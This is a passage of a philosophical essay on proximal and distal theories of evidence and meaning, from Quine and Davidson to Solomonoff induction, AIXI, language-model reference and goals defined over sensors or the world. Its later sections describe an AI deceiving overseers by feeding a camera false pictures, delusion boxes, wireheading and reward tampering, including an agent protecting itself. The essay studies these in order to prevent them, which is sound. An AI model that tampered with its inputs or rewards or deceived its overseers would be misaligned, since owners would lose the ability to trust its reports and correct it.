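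The argument combines two causes, though. Natural selection explains why people's standards suit their surroundings, while common ancestry explains why one person's standards match another's. People who had all inherited the same useless standards would agree just as well. Kemp gives selection a larger role, saying that agreement itself had survival value and that those who did not agree with their fellows tended to leave fewer offspring. In the passage Kemp quotes, Quine claims only that the match between people follows from their shared genes. Confirming either version would require evidence that standards of similarity once varied, that people inherited the differences, and that some variants did better than others.

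Philosophers have also disputed whether natural selection favors true beliefs. Alvin Plantinga argues that it favors beliefs that help a creature survive, whether or not they are true. Hilary Kornblith thinks it does favor ways of forming beliefs that tend to produce true ones. Penelope Maddy and Tyler Burge hold that the fact that an ability evolved does not settle the question either way. The dispute matters less for Quine's purpose than it might seem, because people can agree without being right. If a group of monkeys all mistake a moving branch for a snake and flee, they lose a little time, but reacting this way may help them live longer. Harmony would explain why they flee together, but it would give no reason to think there was a snake.

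*On Two Underappreciated Motifs of Quine's Naturalism* (Hubálek 2025) opens with a note in which Quine calls natural selection "the great solvent" that "dissolves disparateness of neural input into a like output." The note also says that people project similarity onto the world from their own associations. This seems to conflict with the claim that people's standards of similarity fit the environment, since it is unclear what a projected similarity could fit. Hubálek reads Quine as holding that the world exists independently of us, but that we can say how it divides into objects only from within some theory. On this reading, human concepts are tools for coping with the environment and need not copy its structure. The evolutionary argument then requires only that expectations come true. It shows that grouping certain scenes together has been useful, which is weaker than showing that the same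 grouping exists in nature.

Kemp points out that harmony may also be limited to obvious things, such as thunder and rabbits, and to the sounds of words, and that it need not extend to grammar. Quine also explained agreement through biology, which depends on observers agreeing about what they find, but he had long accepted this kind of circularity.

### A centimeter outside the body

In *Word and Object*, Quine sometimes described the stimulus as light and sometimes as the firing of nerves. Kemp's alternative adopts the first description. He asks the reader to imagine recording everything that human senses can detect within an envelope about a centimeter thick around a person's body. He calls the pattern that goes with an observation sentence its stimulus field.

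An experimenter would build up the field from many small records, each of which gives a sentence, a place at the surface of the body, what is present there, and the speaker's verdict. Kemp's examples include these:

| Sentence | Place | What is there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rotten eggs?" | Nose | Hydrogen sulfide | Yes |
| "Barking?" | Left ear | A pure tone | No |
| "Warm?" | Left cheek | Air at 32°C | Yes |
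| "Rabbit?" | Midway between the eyes | A certain pattern of light | Yes |

For vision he imagines a tiny camera between the eyes that records the light arriving over a short interval. The field for one speaker consists of the patterns that dispose her to assent to the sentence and those that dispose her to dissent. To get the field for a community, the experimenter keeps the patterns that have the same effect on at least, say, 95 percent of the speakers tested. A pattern of light that would lead 97 speakers out of 100 to assent to "Rabbit?" goes into the shared field, but one that would lead only 80 to assent does not.

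Stimulus fields are proximal because they lie next to the body and we can describe them without mentioning rabbits. Two people can share them because one person can stand where another stood and receive much the same light, however their nerves are arranged. Kemp thinks that this removes the need to ask who has "witnessed the occasion." In Føllesdal's example of the speaker behind a tree, the light at the speaker's eyes comes from the trunk. The linguist can match the speaker's "no" to that light without imagining how things look to him, so the "no" does not count against translating "Gavagai" as "Rabbit."

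Matching fields also gives the right translation in Davidson's warthog example, because the same kind of light prompts the speaker's "Gavagai" and the interpreter's "Warthog."

### My evidence and ours

The proposal also changes who can have a piece of evidence. In Kemp's account of Quine's later scheme, a person's total evidence is a large collection of pairs, each consisting of an observation sentence and a time when that person was disposed to accept the sentence or its negation. Suppose two of Quine's mineralogists record a smell of rotten eggs at noon. The words and the time are the same, but each sentence has its stimulus meaning only for the person who uses it. The same is true of "Whenever this is heated litholite, it gives off hydrogen sulfide," because it consists of two such sentences. Strictly, each mineralogist has tested a generalization with its own content.

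If the content of "rotten eggs" comes from its stimulus field, both investigators have found hydrogen sulfide at their noses, so they have the same evidence. Kemp considers it "no small thing" that two investigators can share evidence.

Kemp has since extended the idea to people who were not present. He attaches a place and a time to an observation, so that it is permanently true or false. Someone who was absent can then accept it from someone who was there, a third person can accept it from the second, and so on. So a chemist who has performed only a few experiments can have evidence for most of chemistry. Kemp sets trust and reliability aside as separate topics, but he needs some account of them, because a made-up laboratory report could spread in the same way.

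Quine could have accepted much of this without stimulus fields. Journals print sentences, and harmony makes it likely that readers would have given the same verdicts if they had been in the laboratory. Kemp adds something physical that both investigators received, so "our evidence" can mean more than that my evidence and yours led us to say the same thing.

Even so, two speakers can have "the same evidence" when the light at their eyes is quite different. Suppose Ann sees a rabbit from the front while Ben sees it from behind. They share evidence only in the sense that both patterns of light belong to the large class that makes up the field for "Rabbit." The patterns belong to that class because speakers find the two views alike and so say "Rabbit" to both, not because of anything in the light itself. Preestablished harmony was meant to explain why nearly everyone finds the views alike. Kemp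 accepts this, and treats harmony as a topic for the evolutionary study of perception. He describes what two speakers share, but relies on something like Quine's account to explain why they go on sharing it.

### Fakes, warm hands and goggles

Stimulus fields are no better than nerve firings at distinguishing a rabbit from a counterfeit, since a good stuffed rabbit sends the same light to the eye. In Kemp's own example, a translator could put on virtual reality goggles that reproduce the field for "Gavagai," see what looks like a rabbit, and translate accordingly, even though no rabbit is there. Kemp can reply, as Quine did, that this is the right result for a sentence taken as a whole, and that speakers begin to refer to rabbits only once they have learned more of the language.

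Touch raises further difficulties. Kemp recalls from Locke and Berkeley that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cool to the other, so the temperature at the skin doesn't determine whether a subject judges the water warm. He suggests testing "warmer than," which both hands will judge alike, instead of "warm." For "Solid," he records that the subject grasps an object such as a baseball, but a baseball is a distal object. He could record only the pressure on the palm and fingers, though he would then have to say which patterns of pressure count.

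The woman with the reversing goggles is a harder case. Kemp's use of virtual reality goggles implies that the field for vision lies behind them, at the eye. If so, the light that now leads her to say "The rabbit is on the left" is the light that leads other people to say that it is on the right. By the test of stimulus fields, she means "right" by "left," although she talks with her neighbors without trouble. She would fall among the 5 percent whom the shared field can leave out, but leaving her out doesn't explain how her neighbors understand her. Preestablished harmony accounts for her more easily, because it requires only that she group the same scenes together as her neighbors do, which she does once she has adjusted.

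### What Davidson could reply

Davidson's point about the dog that salivates at a bell applies to stimulus fields too. Many patterns of light lead people to say "Rabbit," and we can hardly say what these patterns have in common except that rabbits produce them. Kemp's treatment of creatures with unfamiliar senses supports Davidson. Kemp says that if an alien's assent varied with the magnetic field around its body, the translator would have to find out which events in the environment were changing that field. The translator would still end up with the distal cause.

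Davidson would also say that the skeptical gap remains, since the light at the skin could be the same even if the world were very different. In "Externalisms," he describes the connection between thought and the world as "not inferred, constructed, or discovered, but there from the start." Kemp would answer that this assumes the ability to refer to things, an ability Quine wanted to explain.

Davidson had less reason to quarrel with harmony. He too thought that people can communicate because they share responses to similarity, some inherited and some acquired. He had treated this likeness as a brute fact, while Quine offered an explanation of it. But Quine needed shared scenes to state the likeness, because he could not claim that two people find the same things similar without specifying the things. In this respect harmony resembles the repaired proximal theory that Davidson called a distal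 theory in disguise. *I, You, and It* (Quine, 2000) openly starts from Davidson's triangle, in which one object reflects light at two people and sets off different events in their nerves. Quine began his explanation of agreement with the object, but he did not think that it fixes what the two people mean.

Quine and Davidson differed more deeply over whether harmony without interaction is enough. According to Verheggen's *Davidson's Semantic Externalism* (2018), Davidson held that the physical surroundings help determine what people mean only through their dealings with one another. Natural selection could give two people matching standards even if they never met. Davidson would have compared two such people to his sunflowers, which all turn toward the sun but cannot be wrong about where it is.

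## A machine that predicts its own input: what counts as its evidence

Quine wanted to know how people get from the firing of their receptors to a theory of the world. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, posed a similar problem for an ideal machine that receives 0s and 1s one at a time and has to predict what comes next. The comparison is only an analogy, since Solomonoff wanted to define good prediction, not explain human knowledge. It is useful because the machine's evidence is clearly the string of digits it has received so far.

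### Two programs, one string of readings

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, explains the method, which goes by the name of Solomonoff induction. Every computer program that prints 0s and 1s counts as a possible source of the string. A program that is *n* bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This favors simple explanations. It also reflects the fact that the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit, so a long program has many more rivals of its own length. The machine then repeats two steps:

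1. When a digit arrives, the machine discards every program that prints a different digit at that place or has stopped printing.
2. It adds up the weights of the remaining programs that print 1 next and divides by the total weight of all the remaining programs. The result is the probability it gives to a 1.

Suppose the machine's only instrument is a color sensor pointed at a lamp that alternates between red and green every second. The sensor sends 1 for red (R) and 0 for green (G). The first six readings are R, G, R, G, R, G, and every later reading is R. To keep the arithmetic easy, we will consider only three programs and pretend they are very short.

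| What the program simulates | Length | Starting weight | Share after seven readings | Share after eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp alternates and the sensor works | 8 bits | 1/256 | 76% | 0% |
| The lamp stays red from the seventh second and the sensor works | 10 bits | 1/1024 | 19% | 80% |
| The lamp alternates, but the sensor sticks at red from the seventh second | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 5% | 20% |

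All three programs print the first seven readings correctly, and the machine assigns a probability of 76 percent to G as the eighth reading. The eighth reading is R, so the machine discards the 8-bit program. The other two keep their weights of 1/1024 and 1/4096, which makes the odds between them 4 to 1.

These odds will never change, because the 10-bit and 12-bit programs print the same readings forever, even though they describe different worlds. The machine keeps both programs if another R arrives and discards both if a G arrives. Bayes's rule gives the same result. It multiplies the old odds by the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses assign to the new reading, and this ratio is 1 as long as both programs survive.

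The machine's evidence is therefore proximal by construction. It keeps or rejects a program only on the basis of the readings the program prints, whatever the lamp is doing. The measure of success that Soares describes is also proximal, since it sums the logarithms of the probabilities a learner gave to the digits that arrived. A learner that gives nearly all its weight to the red lamp will get the same score as one that gives nearly all its weight to the stuck sensor, though at most one of them is right about the lamp. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the machine's predictions converge to the true probabilities for any string from a computable source, but this does not show that the machine will be right about the lamp.

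The figure of 4 to 1 also depends on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect a programming language. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the weights are relative to this choice and that no computer can calculate them exactly. In another language, the program with the stuck sensor might need 10 bits and the program with the red lamp 12, which would reverse the odds. Neth mentions the reply that different languages lead to the same results as more data arrive. This is a good reply about predictions, but it does not help us choose between two programs that make the same predictions.

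The two programs are a small example of the skeptical gap Davidson found in Quine's view. Quine was willing to call an equally good rival theory false because it is not ours, but Solomonoff's machine keeps a fifth of the weight on the stuck-sensor program for as long as the readings continue.

### Turning the sensor

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's problem to AIXI, an ideal agent that can act. Each turn, AIXI sends out an action and receives an observation that includes a reward, a number from 0 to 1. It uses the same weights to calculate the expected reward of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence. The reward is part of the input, so AIXI's goal is proximal, like its evidence.

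An agent can sometimes separate two hypotheses that a passive observer could not. Suppose AIXI can turn the color sensor toward a green card. The program with the working sensor then prints G and the program with the stuck sensor prints R, so one reading decides between them. The man who mistook the garden hose for rain did much the same when he opened the door. The odds between two programs stay fixed only if both predict the same readings whatever the agent does. Still, AIXI will turn the sensor only if it calculates that doing so will lead to more reward, and learning the lamp's true color might not increase its reward.

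### The world inside a program

The shortest of Solomonoff's programs for producing a long string of readings may simulate the things that caused the readings, rather than describe patterns in them. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, point out that the laws of physics are not enough for this, because they give no observer a special place. The program also needs what they call bridge rules, which locate the agent in the simulated world and translate its physical state into, for example, a camera's pixel values. In the lamp example, one program's bridge rule is to print R when the lamp is red and G when it is green. The other program follows the same rule for six seconds and then prints R whatever color the lamp is.

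A learner that can test its hypotheses only against its own input has entirely proximal evidence, but its hypotheses can still be about distal things such as lamps. Quine said something similar of people when he kept the stimulus at the nerves but called his semantics as distal as Davidson's. The machine shows that Quine's two claims are consistent.

Davidson could ask what makes the program a theory about lamps. The word "lamp" in the table is a human reader's label for part of the program, and the computer would print the same digits without it. Another reader could take that part to stand for everything except the lamp, just as Quine reinterpreted "rabbit" to be true of rabbit complements. Quine had an answer for people, because they learn the word "lamp" from one another in the presence of lamps, but Solomonoff's machine has nobody to learn from.

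Machines also make it easy to construct a case like Davidson's warthog that avoids Bergström's objection, because two copies of a program, unlike two people, can receive exactly the same input. Suppose an engineer connects one copy to a normal color sensor and the other to a sensor with its red and green wires swapped. The first sensor faces a lamp that shows red, green, red, and the second faces one that shows green, red, green. Both copies receive R, G, R and respond identically. If each displays the word "red" whenever it receives R, someone who translates by matching inputs will translate the word the same way for both. But the second copy displays "red" when its lamp is green, so anyone who relies on its display to learn the lamp's color needs to translate its "red" as "green." Davidson seems to be right about translation here, even though the input, which is all that either program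 has to work with, is the same for both.

### Hypotheses about the sensor

Bensinger (2013), in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, proposes to make the link between world and data an explicit part of each hypothesis. His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives colors in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile in a three-by-three grid of white, black and gray tiles, and that the four colors come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit what Cai has received:

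- On Hypothesis A, black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. The laws by which tiles change are complicated. Neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third.
- On Hypothesis B, the colors correspond to the tiles in the same way, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan, as if it were black. The only law is that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades.

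Hypothesis A has a simple rule for reading the world and complicated physics, while Hypothesis B has simple physics and a sense organ that misreads some tiles. Bensinger calls the rule for reading the world a bridge hypothesis when the agent treats it as a belief whose probability can change with new data. The agent can use later colors to decide between A and B, because the two hypotheses lead to different predictions.

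Both the world and the bridge have to count toward a hypothesis's complexity. If complicated bridges added nothing to it, Bensinger says, one could hold that the universe is a single apricot and connect each of its atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridge were allowed, the agent would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states. This second mistake resembles Hume's identification of bodies with sense impressions.

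The designs differ in what they can express about the stuck color sensor.

| Design | How it can represent the sensor sticking at red |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's machine | As an unlabeled part of some program that prints R |
| An agent with one fixed rule, that R means red | It cannot; the lamp has to have stayed red |
| An agent with bridge hypotheses | The lamp alternates, but the sensor now sends R for both colors |

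Bensinger rejects the fixed rule because the designers are uncertain how an agent's perceptions arise from the physical world, and the agent's hardware may change. In the lamp example, the rule would force the agent to revise its theory of physics whenever a wire came loose.

An agent with a bridge hypothesis still faces the problem of the two programs, because if two hypotheses lead to the same readings whatever the agent does, it can choose between them only by their simplicity. But the agent can now treat the sensor as another physical object. If it also had a camera and saw that sensors of the same make often stick in cold weather, it could raise the probability that its own had stuck. Solomonoff's machine might do this too, if its best programs happened to simulate all the sensors in the same way, but the method does not require it to keep track of a sensor at all.

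Bensinger's data are the internal facts that an agent uses to revise its hypotheses, so he doesn't place the evidence at the lamp either. In a person, these facts come after light has set off nerve signals and the visual cortex has reconstructed a scene, so they are further in than Quine's nerve endings. They also include facts about the agent itself, such as how much memory it is using, whereas Quine counted only outward-facing receptors.

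### Putting the learner in its own world

Bensinger and Soares regard the bridge as part of a larger unsolved problem they call naturalized induction. Solomonoff's machine and AIXI are separate from the worlds they learn about. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between learner and world through which "only sensory bits and action bits can pass." A real machine has no such barrier, since heat, dust and technicians can all affect it directly.

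Soares illustrates this with a game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes and may take one. It can also break into the box and take all ten, but only by doing a very long calculation, and the box destroys the prizes if its thermometer registers too much heat from the agent. The agent's choice of what to calculate therefore affects the result without passing through its official output. Similarly, a color sensor could stick because the processor next to it had overheated.

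Restricting Solomonoff's machine to programs that a real computer could run does not put it inside its own world. Suppose it is limited to programs that take at most *t* steps between one reading and the next. It needs more than *t* steps to run them all, so a world that contains it also takes more than *t* steps, and the machine would give that world zero probability. Soares lists other questions that nobody had answered, such as what it means for a program to contain an agent and how to score an agent that can build itself new sensors.

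Quine would have liked the aim, since he counted nerve endings among the things science describes. An agent with hypotheses about its own sensor is closer to his picture than Solomonoff's machine is.

Kosoy and Appel have further objections to the older setting, one of which involves a towel thrown over a robot's camera. The towel turns every pixel black, which is easy to describe in terms of the input but is a complicated physical event. A program can therefore follow ordinary physics until all the pixels turn black and do something bizarre afterward, with only a slight increase in length. If the exception took three extra bits, the program would have an eighth of the weight of one without it. The agent would then be quite unsure what happens after the towel lands, but Kosoy and Appel write that "Throwing a towel on the camera should not break physics." The same problem arises with a sensor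 that starts to send nothing but R.

Kosoy and Appel also argue that the difficulty of specifying a bridge gives the agent odd starting beliefs. Specifying how a random clump of dust in outer space connects to the data is about as hard as specifying how a robot does, so the agent begins by treating the two as about equally plausible locations for itself. They add that a few thousand bits of data may not settle the matter, because practical learning methods, unlike Solomonoff's ideal one, can need far more data as hypotheses get more complicated.

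Their own proposal does without separate bridge rules. A hypothesis in it is a joint belief about the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform uses this belief to work out which computations the physical world carries out. The agent can then locate itself by finding where the world runs the agent's program, and on what input. In the stuck sensor case, the hypothesis describes a world in which the lamp alternates while the agent's program runs on the input R, R, R. The evidence is still at the agent's input, but it is now a fact about the world that the hypothesis describes. The mathematics uses sets of probability distributions instead of single ones. The theory also restricts what an agent can want in a way that seems to conflict with human preferences. In a later review, Kosoy called this conflict the strongest objection to the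 theory.

### Words learned from text

Language models raise the question of distal content in a practical form, because they learn mostly from text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain that engineers first train a model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a collection that may contain trillions of words, and then train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked. During the first stage, the model's input is much like Solomonoff's string. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a model therefore only predicts words, since the task that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Even so, one can ask how a model's word "rabbit" could refer to rabbits if the model has only ever received words.

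Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer with an example. Ants crawling in the sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." A logic student called Luke sends a friend the same words. The ants' tracks mean nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. Luke got the claim from a one-sentence article, which is all he has ever read about Peano. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano rather than to Gödel, because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

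A language model trained on the same article receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's lack of contact with the world does not prevent its words from referring. They leave open whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the way Luke does. Their account is distal, though the causal chain from Peano to the model is much longer than the one from a rabbit to an eye and consists mostly of other people's words.

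Several critics think this leaves out the speaker's intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen rely on Saul Kripke's theory of names, but Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, points out that Kripke required each new user of a name to intend to refer to the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen had discussed a version of this intention undemanding enough for a small child to have, and had left open whether language models have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, say that a speaker can intend to refer to something while knowing nothing about its nature, so Luke's ignorance of Peano does not show that he can do without the intention. They allow that people can still get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what a model prints.

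Others think the outputs are meaningful but disagree about why. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* uses Kripke's theory to argue that the names in models' outputs refer. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's claim that a chain of communication connects those names to people, and appeals instead to the intentions of the model's designers. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a proper theory of human language covers chatbots without any changes. People have intentions when they speak, but what they produce can differ from what they have in mind.

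Ostertag's main objection is closer to the dispute between Quine and Davidson. He asks why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Throughout the word's history, oxygen has been present wherever H₂O has, so that history cannot explain why the word refers to one and not the other. Deferring to chemists does not help, because they require different degrees of purity for a warm bath and a delicate experiment. Davidson knew of this difficulty. Verheggen (2020), in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller*, describes the cause of a thought as "doubly indeterminate," in width as well as distance. The rabbit's parents are too far back along the causal chain, while the oxygen is in the right place but is only part of what is there.

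The objection shows that causal history alone does not fix what "water" refers to, even for people. It leaves open the possibility that a model's word refers, because whatever makes the word refer to water and not oxygen when people use it might have fixed its reference before the word reached the model.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look at a model's internal states instead of the history of its words. They argue that adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient to connect these states to the world. A system that links the word "football" to images of a football pitch has linked one representation to another, and something still has to connect the images to football. One could say the same about linking "Rabbit" to patterns of firing receptors.

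According to the theories they draw on, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the state because it does. The state must also have a history that gives it the function of carrying this information, since otherwise nothing would count as a mistake. For instance, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges can fire when a drawing merely suggests an edge. This account closely resembles the distal theory of usual causes, on which the man at the window is wrong about the hose because of how he learned to talk about rain.

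Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models can acquire such states in two ways. When people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, training favors states that track the facts. In some limited areas, predicting text may be enough, because tracking what the text is about helps to predict it. The first way depends on how carefully people check, since if they reward whatever sounds right, training will favor states that track that instead.

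Davidson would probably have asked for triangulation as well, which depends on what he called "common distal stimuli" (quoted by James in *Triangulating Triangulation*). A user who types "It's raining here" is responding to rain, but the model is responding to the sentence. A model that received pictures of the same street would come closer to sharing that stimulus with the user. A camera might therefore matter more to Davidson than it does to Coelho Mollo and Millière, though the model would also need some grasp of the difference between getting things right and getting them wrong.

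In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, Denson (2025) draws on Davidson's attack on the third dogma to dispute Beatrice Fazi's suggestion that language models create self-enclosed worlds. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, compares efforts to find out what AI systems believe and want with radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter has only behavior to go on, but David Lewis proposed a version that starts from all the physical facts, and Chalmers notes that this leaves room for evidence about a system's internal mechanisms. Researchers can inspect the numbers inside a language model, whereas Quine's linguist did not observe speakers' nerves. But if meaning depends on distal causes, researchers cannot determine it from those numbers alone. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, call it "wrong-headed through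 and through" to look for what a word refers to in a system's internal computations.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with the case of Izzy, a man who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that shows text and sends his replies. They say that if he learns to use it well, his "Peano" refers to Peano. Stroud thought that his man in the locked room, who is in nearly the same position as Izzy, could know nothing about the world outside. The two conclusions are compatible, because a person can refer to something without knowing anything about it, as Luke refers to Peano even though his only evidence about Peano is one false sentence.

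## A diamond watched by a camera: goals over sensor readings or over the world

Solomonoff's machine only has to predict its input. An agent also acts, so its designers have to choose whether its goal is about its input or about the world. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by controlling the machinery of a vault. The diamond's owners watch the room through a camera.

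Suppose the system has two plans. If it guards the vault, the diamond stays with probability 0.9, and the camera shows it if and only if it is there. If it instead feeds the camera a false picture, the owners are certain to see a diamond, but the real one stays with probability 0.5.

| Plan | Probability that the camera shows a diamond | Probability that the diamond is in the vault |
|---|---|---|
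| Guard the vault | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Feed the camera a false picture | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the system scores 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Its expected score for each plan is the number in the middle column, so it chooses the false picture (1 against 0.9). If it instead scores 1 when the diamond is in the vault, its expected scores are in the last column, and it chooses to guard the vault (0.9 against 0.5). The camera and the system's beliefs are the same in both cases, and only the goal differs.

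An environmental goal is a goal over states of the world. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives an example in which the designers want an apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only a video image and a signal from a person who presses a button.

A goal can also mix the diamond and the picture, with weights *w* and 1 − *w*. Guarding the vault then scores 0.9 whatever *w* is, while faking the picture scores 1 − 0.5*w*, so the system guards the vault when *w* is more than 0.2. If guarding worked only 60 percent of the time, *w* would have to be more than 0.8, so a mixture that is safe for an easy task may fail for a hard one.

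The owners could install a better camera. If faking the picture then worked only 80 percent of the time, even a system whose only goal was the picture would guard the vault. But a more capable system might raise that success rate to 95 percent and go back to faking the picture. Christiano and colleagues favor having many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them. They would rather not have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

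### The delusion box

The false picture is an example of a delusion box, Ring and Orseau's term in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) for any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own input. Everything the world sends to the agent passes through the box, which runs a program the agent writes. Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents, all variants of AIXI, and asked which would use the box.

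- A reinforcement-learning agent wants the reward in its input to be high. It uses the box to set the reward to 1, the maximum.
- A goal-seeking agent wants its observations to meet some condition as soon as possible. It uses the box to produce those observations.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to predict its next input correctly. It makes the box send something easy to predict.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible. It does not consistently use the box, because the box's output tells it nothing more about the world outside.

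The reinforcement-learning agent must first be fairly sure that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and *r* the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), if we generously assume that the agent would get the full reward in a world with no box. Using the box is better once *P* is greater than 1/(2 − *r*). With *r* at 0.9, as in the vault, the agent will use the box by the time it is 91 percent sure that the box exists. If guarding worked only half the time, 67 percent would be enough.

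The goal-seeking agent will try the box at a much lower probability. Each step of delay halves the value it places on reaching its goal. If securing the diamond takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the agent will try the box at any probability above 1 in 128.

The prediction-seeking agent can use Solomonoff's method. While it only watches, it tries to learn how the world works. Once it can control its input, it blocks input from the world, because the world is harder to predict than a program it wrote. The knowledge-seeking agent is more like Quine's mineralogists, who heated their crystal because the result might show that they were wrong.

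Ring and Orseau presented these results as arguments rather than full proofs. They also noticed that, of the three agents that use the box, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves, while the reinforcement-learning agent replaces only its reward and still receives the rest of its input. If the world can also alter the agent's code, the reinforcement-learning agent comes to act much like one whose only goal is survival. A vault system of this kind would have a reason to protect itself and its false picture but not the diamond.

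*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposes more realistic experiments, such as physics simulations in which an agent could alter the light waves around it and so distort what it perceives. Such an agent could also manipulate Kemp's stimulus field, the pattern of light and sound just outside the body, so defining its goal over that field instead of over its sensor readings would not prevent the tampering.

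### Hibbard's dogs

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggested that an agent should use its observations and actions to build a model of the world, then calculate how well things are going from the state of the model. He compared this with how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are in the kitchen, and because he hears nothing he supposes they are resting. He wants them to be well, so he would avoid anything that gave him a false idea of how they were. Watching a film changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs, because he knows films are make-believe.

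He then proved, for a very simple world, that such an agent would refuse a delusion box. The world has three on-off variables that normally repeat a sequence of seven configurations. Each step has a 1 percent chance of disturbing the sequence. The agent sees two of the variables and scores a point whenever its own on-off choice matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. An agent that has learned the sequence will not overwrite its observations, because it predicts that it would gradually lose track of the hidden variable. After fifty steps, the chance that nothing has disturbed the sequence is about 60 percent.

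This agent's evidence is as proximal as that of Solomonoff's machine, yet its goal concerns something it never observes.

Hibbard acknowledged that he had shown this only by examples, not for a whole class of agents. The agent avoids the box only because it needs information. In a world without random disturbances, an agent that had learned the sequence would need no further observations and have no reason to keep its view clear. The argument about the vault has a similar gap. If the false picture left the diamond's chances at 0.9, an agent that cared only about the diamond would be indifferent between the two plans, even though one deceives the owners.

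The designers also have to describe the goal before the agent has built its model. Hibbard's example is the goal of keeping John Smith healthy. The agent has to find things in its model that match the descriptions of John Smith and "healthy," and if it finds nothing, it fails or keeps looking. The model must also be accurate. In a shorter piece, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard writes that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

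Another approach keeps the reward signal but changes how the agent uses it. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that treats reward as evidence about which states of the world are good, rather than as its goal. A delusion that returns a reward of 1 in every state gives such an agent no evidence.

### Why an agent should judge plans by its present model

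In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. The agent might change the rule that calculates the reward or the information that the rule receives. They illustrate changing the information with a small grid on which an agent gets rewards for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if taping little pictures to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

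To find out when an agent has a reason to tamper, they draw diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to bring about an event only if a path of arrows leads from its action through the event to its reward. In the vault, a path runs from the action to the camera feed, then to the picture and the reward. If a design has no such path, the agent has no incentive to tamper. Otherwise, whether it has an incentive depends on the numbers.

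One option, following Hibbard, is to make rewards depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. But those beliefs can change, so the designers have to specify which ones count. Suppose the vault system keeps training its model on whatever the camera shows. After a month of false pictures, the new model might be 99 percent sure that the diamond is there.

| What the score depends on | Guard | False picture | Choice |
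|---|---|---|---|
| The picture | 0.9 | 1 | False picture |
| How sure the later model will be of the diamond | 0.9 | 0.99 | False picture |
| The present model's prediction about the diamond | 0.9 | 0.5 | Guard |

A system that judged plans by its later beliefs would be trying to make itself believe that the diamond was safe. Its goal would still be proximal, but would concern its own beliefs instead of the camera's readings. It should compare the plans using its present model, which accounts for the false picture and gives the diamond only an even chance of being safe. The problem would not arise if the system reliably remembered what it had done, but training might overwrite the memory.

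Everitt and colleagues also give a more technical reason. One model may record 90 percent confidence in some state as (0.9, 0.1), and another may record it as (0.1, 0.9). If the second model replaced the first, a reward rule based on these numbers would encourage the opposite behavior, even though nothing in the world had changed.

An agent that judges by its present model can still learn, since it can use its new model for later decisions. But if it expects to choose differently once its model changes, it may try to preserve the present one. It has no incentive to interfere with future models if it plans as though it will always choose by its present model. Everitt and colleagues conclude that, for an agent that plans this way, rewards based on belief solve the problem, provided that the reward rule reads the beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it is succeeding.

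They also point out that holding a photograph in front of a camera does not change how the camera works, since it still shows whatever is in front of it. We call this tampering because we care about the diamond, not the nearest cause of the picture. The designers therefore have to choose among causes, as a distal theorist does.

### A sandwich, a photograph and a virtual room

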